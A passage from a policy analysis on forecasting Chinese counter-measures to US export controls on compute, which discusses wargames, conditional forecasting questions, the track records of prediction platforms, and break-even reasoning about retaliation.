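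These patterns come from the memories of three facilitators, whom an outside specialist interviewed using a set procedure. The facilitators also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. They would probably find it harder still to play a Chinese commerce minister.

Games are good at finding moves that belong on the list and misunderstandings that could lead to escalation, but they are a poor source of probabilities. The CNAS team ran its game once, and a single run in which China retaliates is compatible with almost any chance of retaliation. A hundred runs would show precisely how often those players retaliate under those rules, but the organisers would still have to show that Chinese officials behave the same way. Green showed that the most common outcome in a set of role-plays is usually the right one, but he did not test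 whether something that happens in 60% of role-plays happens 60% of the time in the world.

### Conditional questions and their scored record

Forecasters can test their probabilities by asking questions that events will later settle. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, which is what *P(r | a)* means in the formula for a full forecast. For the remote-access rule, a useful set might be:

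- If the rule is still fully in force on 17 February 2027, will China announce a new or revived restriction on exporting any mineral within 60 days?
- If BIS has suspended or narrowed the rule by that date, will China announce such a restriction within the same period?
- If China announces one, will BIS suspend or narrow the rule within 90 days?

The first two questions are meant to be compared. Suppose forecasters answer 30% to the first and 10% to the second. The rule may not account for the whole difference of 20 percentage points, because Washington is more likely to keep it if relations are already bad, and bad relations make Chinese restrictions more likely anyway. The third question covers the second-round response. Forecasters can score a conditional question only if its condition comes true, so most questions in a large set will never be scored.

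Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a related approach in 2020. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) explains that crowds do well on specific near-term events but struggle with the large questions policymakers ask. CSET therefore wrote three scenarios for AI and tensions between the United States and China, and divided each into things that about 1,000 volunteers could forecast, such as the level of trade between the two countries. CSET's *Future Indices* describes comparing those forecasts with projections from past data. A large gap meant the crowd expected a break in the trend. This is a good way to choose early signs, but it doesn't require forecasters to say how China would react to a particular American rule.

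The project later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has ended. Its archive holds 298 scored questions. In the initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China...* (2020), the crowd gave a 64% chance that Washington would impose no new controls on any of five Chinese chipmakers, and Washington imposed none. Another of its questions, *Will the price of the rare earth compound dysprosium oxide...*, tested whether a supply crisis like that of 2010 might return.

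The forecasting website Metaculus has scored similar questions. One was *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute before 2025?* (will_aldred, 2024). Another, *Will China enact an export ban on a rare earth element...* (Metaculus, 2025), is the closest to a test of Chinese counter-controls.

| Event | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No new US controls on five Chinese chipmakers in 2021 | 64% | Happened |
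| Dysprosium oxide at $1,000 per kilogram before July 2024 | 1% | Did not happen |
| US limits on Chinese developers' cloud access before 2025 | 1% | Did not happen |
| Chinese ban on rare-earth exports to the US before September 2025 | 1% | Did not happen |

The forecasts provide little evidence about whether crowds can foresee retaliation, even though they look excellent. None of the questions was conditional, and none of the three unlikely events occurred. If each event had had a 10% chance, the probability that none would occur would still have been 0.9³, or 73%. We therefore cannot tell from this record whether the crowd judged the risk correctly or underestimated it tenfold.

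The rare-earth question was also about the wrong measure. It opened on 30 June 2025, after Chinese licensing had already stopped some car plants. China did not need a formal ban to cause a shortage, so the correct answer of "no" would have falsely reassured a carmaker. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *In 2024, will China introduce new export tariffs on rare earth elements?*, had a similar problem. It resolved as "no" a few weeks after China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A better question would specify the effect rather than the legal instrument, for instance whether magnet exports to the United States will fall by half for two months running.

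Questions about later rounds are rarer. Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement...* (2025) came close to asking about a second-round response. It opened on 30 May and closed on 12 June, as the two governments were settling their dispute over rare earths and design software. But a deal on either tariffs or export controls would have counted, so a forecaster could have been right without predicting whether Washington would relax its controls.

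Some forecasting questions attract too few forecasters to be useful. Metaculus' *By Dec 31, 2030, will China impose new export controls on at least one additional semiconductor mineral?* (2025) had a forecast of 78.5% from two people. It opened the day before China announced licence requirements for five more rare earths, and whether these resolve the question depends on what counts as a semiconductor mineral.

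A conditional question can also cover how long a restriction would last. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes one on how long a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine would last if it began in 2025, and the crowd gave a 68% chance that it would last less than 30 days. The same wording would work for a mineral restriction, and the forecast would supply the value of *R* in the damage formula.

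A small group of specialists may forecast as well as a crowd. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares crowd forecasts of China's progress in chipmaking machines with the Delphi method, in which experts give their forecasts, see the group's reasons and then revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026), the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. But those forecasts concern self-supply, where engineering knowledge helps, and Green found no such advantage for expertise in predicting what people in a conflict will decide.

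### Objections to branching

The number of branches can grow quickly. Four responses and three replies make twelve paths, and three rounds make 12³, or 1,728. That is too many to write up as scenarios, and a busy minister might not have time to read even five. But most of these paths differ in ways that do not affect the decision. In the worked example, four branches merge into three if the official considers only compute. It also makes sense to stop adding rounds once another would not change the choice of policy. A rare path can stay in the calculation without being written up as its own scenario.

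A more serious objection is that the probabilities are guesses made to look precise. Leaving them out doesn't solve this, because a fixed-response forecast gives "no response" a probability of 100%. Break-even values make the guesses easier to handle. In the example, if there is an even chance that the first state gives way, the official only needs to judge whether the probability of a counter-control is above or below 43%.

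Sometimes the evidence does not settle the choice. China answered four of seven American tightenings within two weeks, and two of the four answers led Washington to withdraw or suspend something. With *p* = 57% and *q* = 50%, the official in the example would reject the controls. If the doubtful case of May 2025 does not count, *p* falls to 43% and *q* to 33%. The break-even value of *p* is then about 53%, so the official would adopt the controls. The American concessions were also much smaller than the one in the example. The official should treat the choice as close and look for a policy that does reasonably well in both cases, such as building a stock of magnets before the controls take effect.

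Forecasting a threat can also make it stronger. Relaxed controls give the rival in the example 80 units of compute where it would otherwise have 55, a gain of 25. If a counter-control costs the rival the equivalent of 10 units, it pays as a bargaining move whenever

25q > 10,

or when the chance that the first state gives way is above 40%. A government that published its own estimate of 50% would be inviting retaliation, while one that convinced its rival that the figure was 30% would discourage it. Companies can make matters worse as well, as gallium buyers probably did when they rushed to build up stocks.

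This is a good reason to keep some estimates private, especially how large a shortage the government would tolerate before giving way. It is a weaker reason to leave retaliation out of published scenarios, because Beijing already saw in 2025 that its rare-earth restrictions could bring American concessions. Gilboy and Heginbotham recommend that the United States and its allies prepare some sanctions in advance and tell China about them, so that China knows what penalties economic pressure on Taiwan would bring. Publicizing defensive preparations can also help. A rival that knows about a large stockpile is less tempted to cut off supplies, because it would have to sustain the cut-off for longer, and lose more sales, before hurting anyone.
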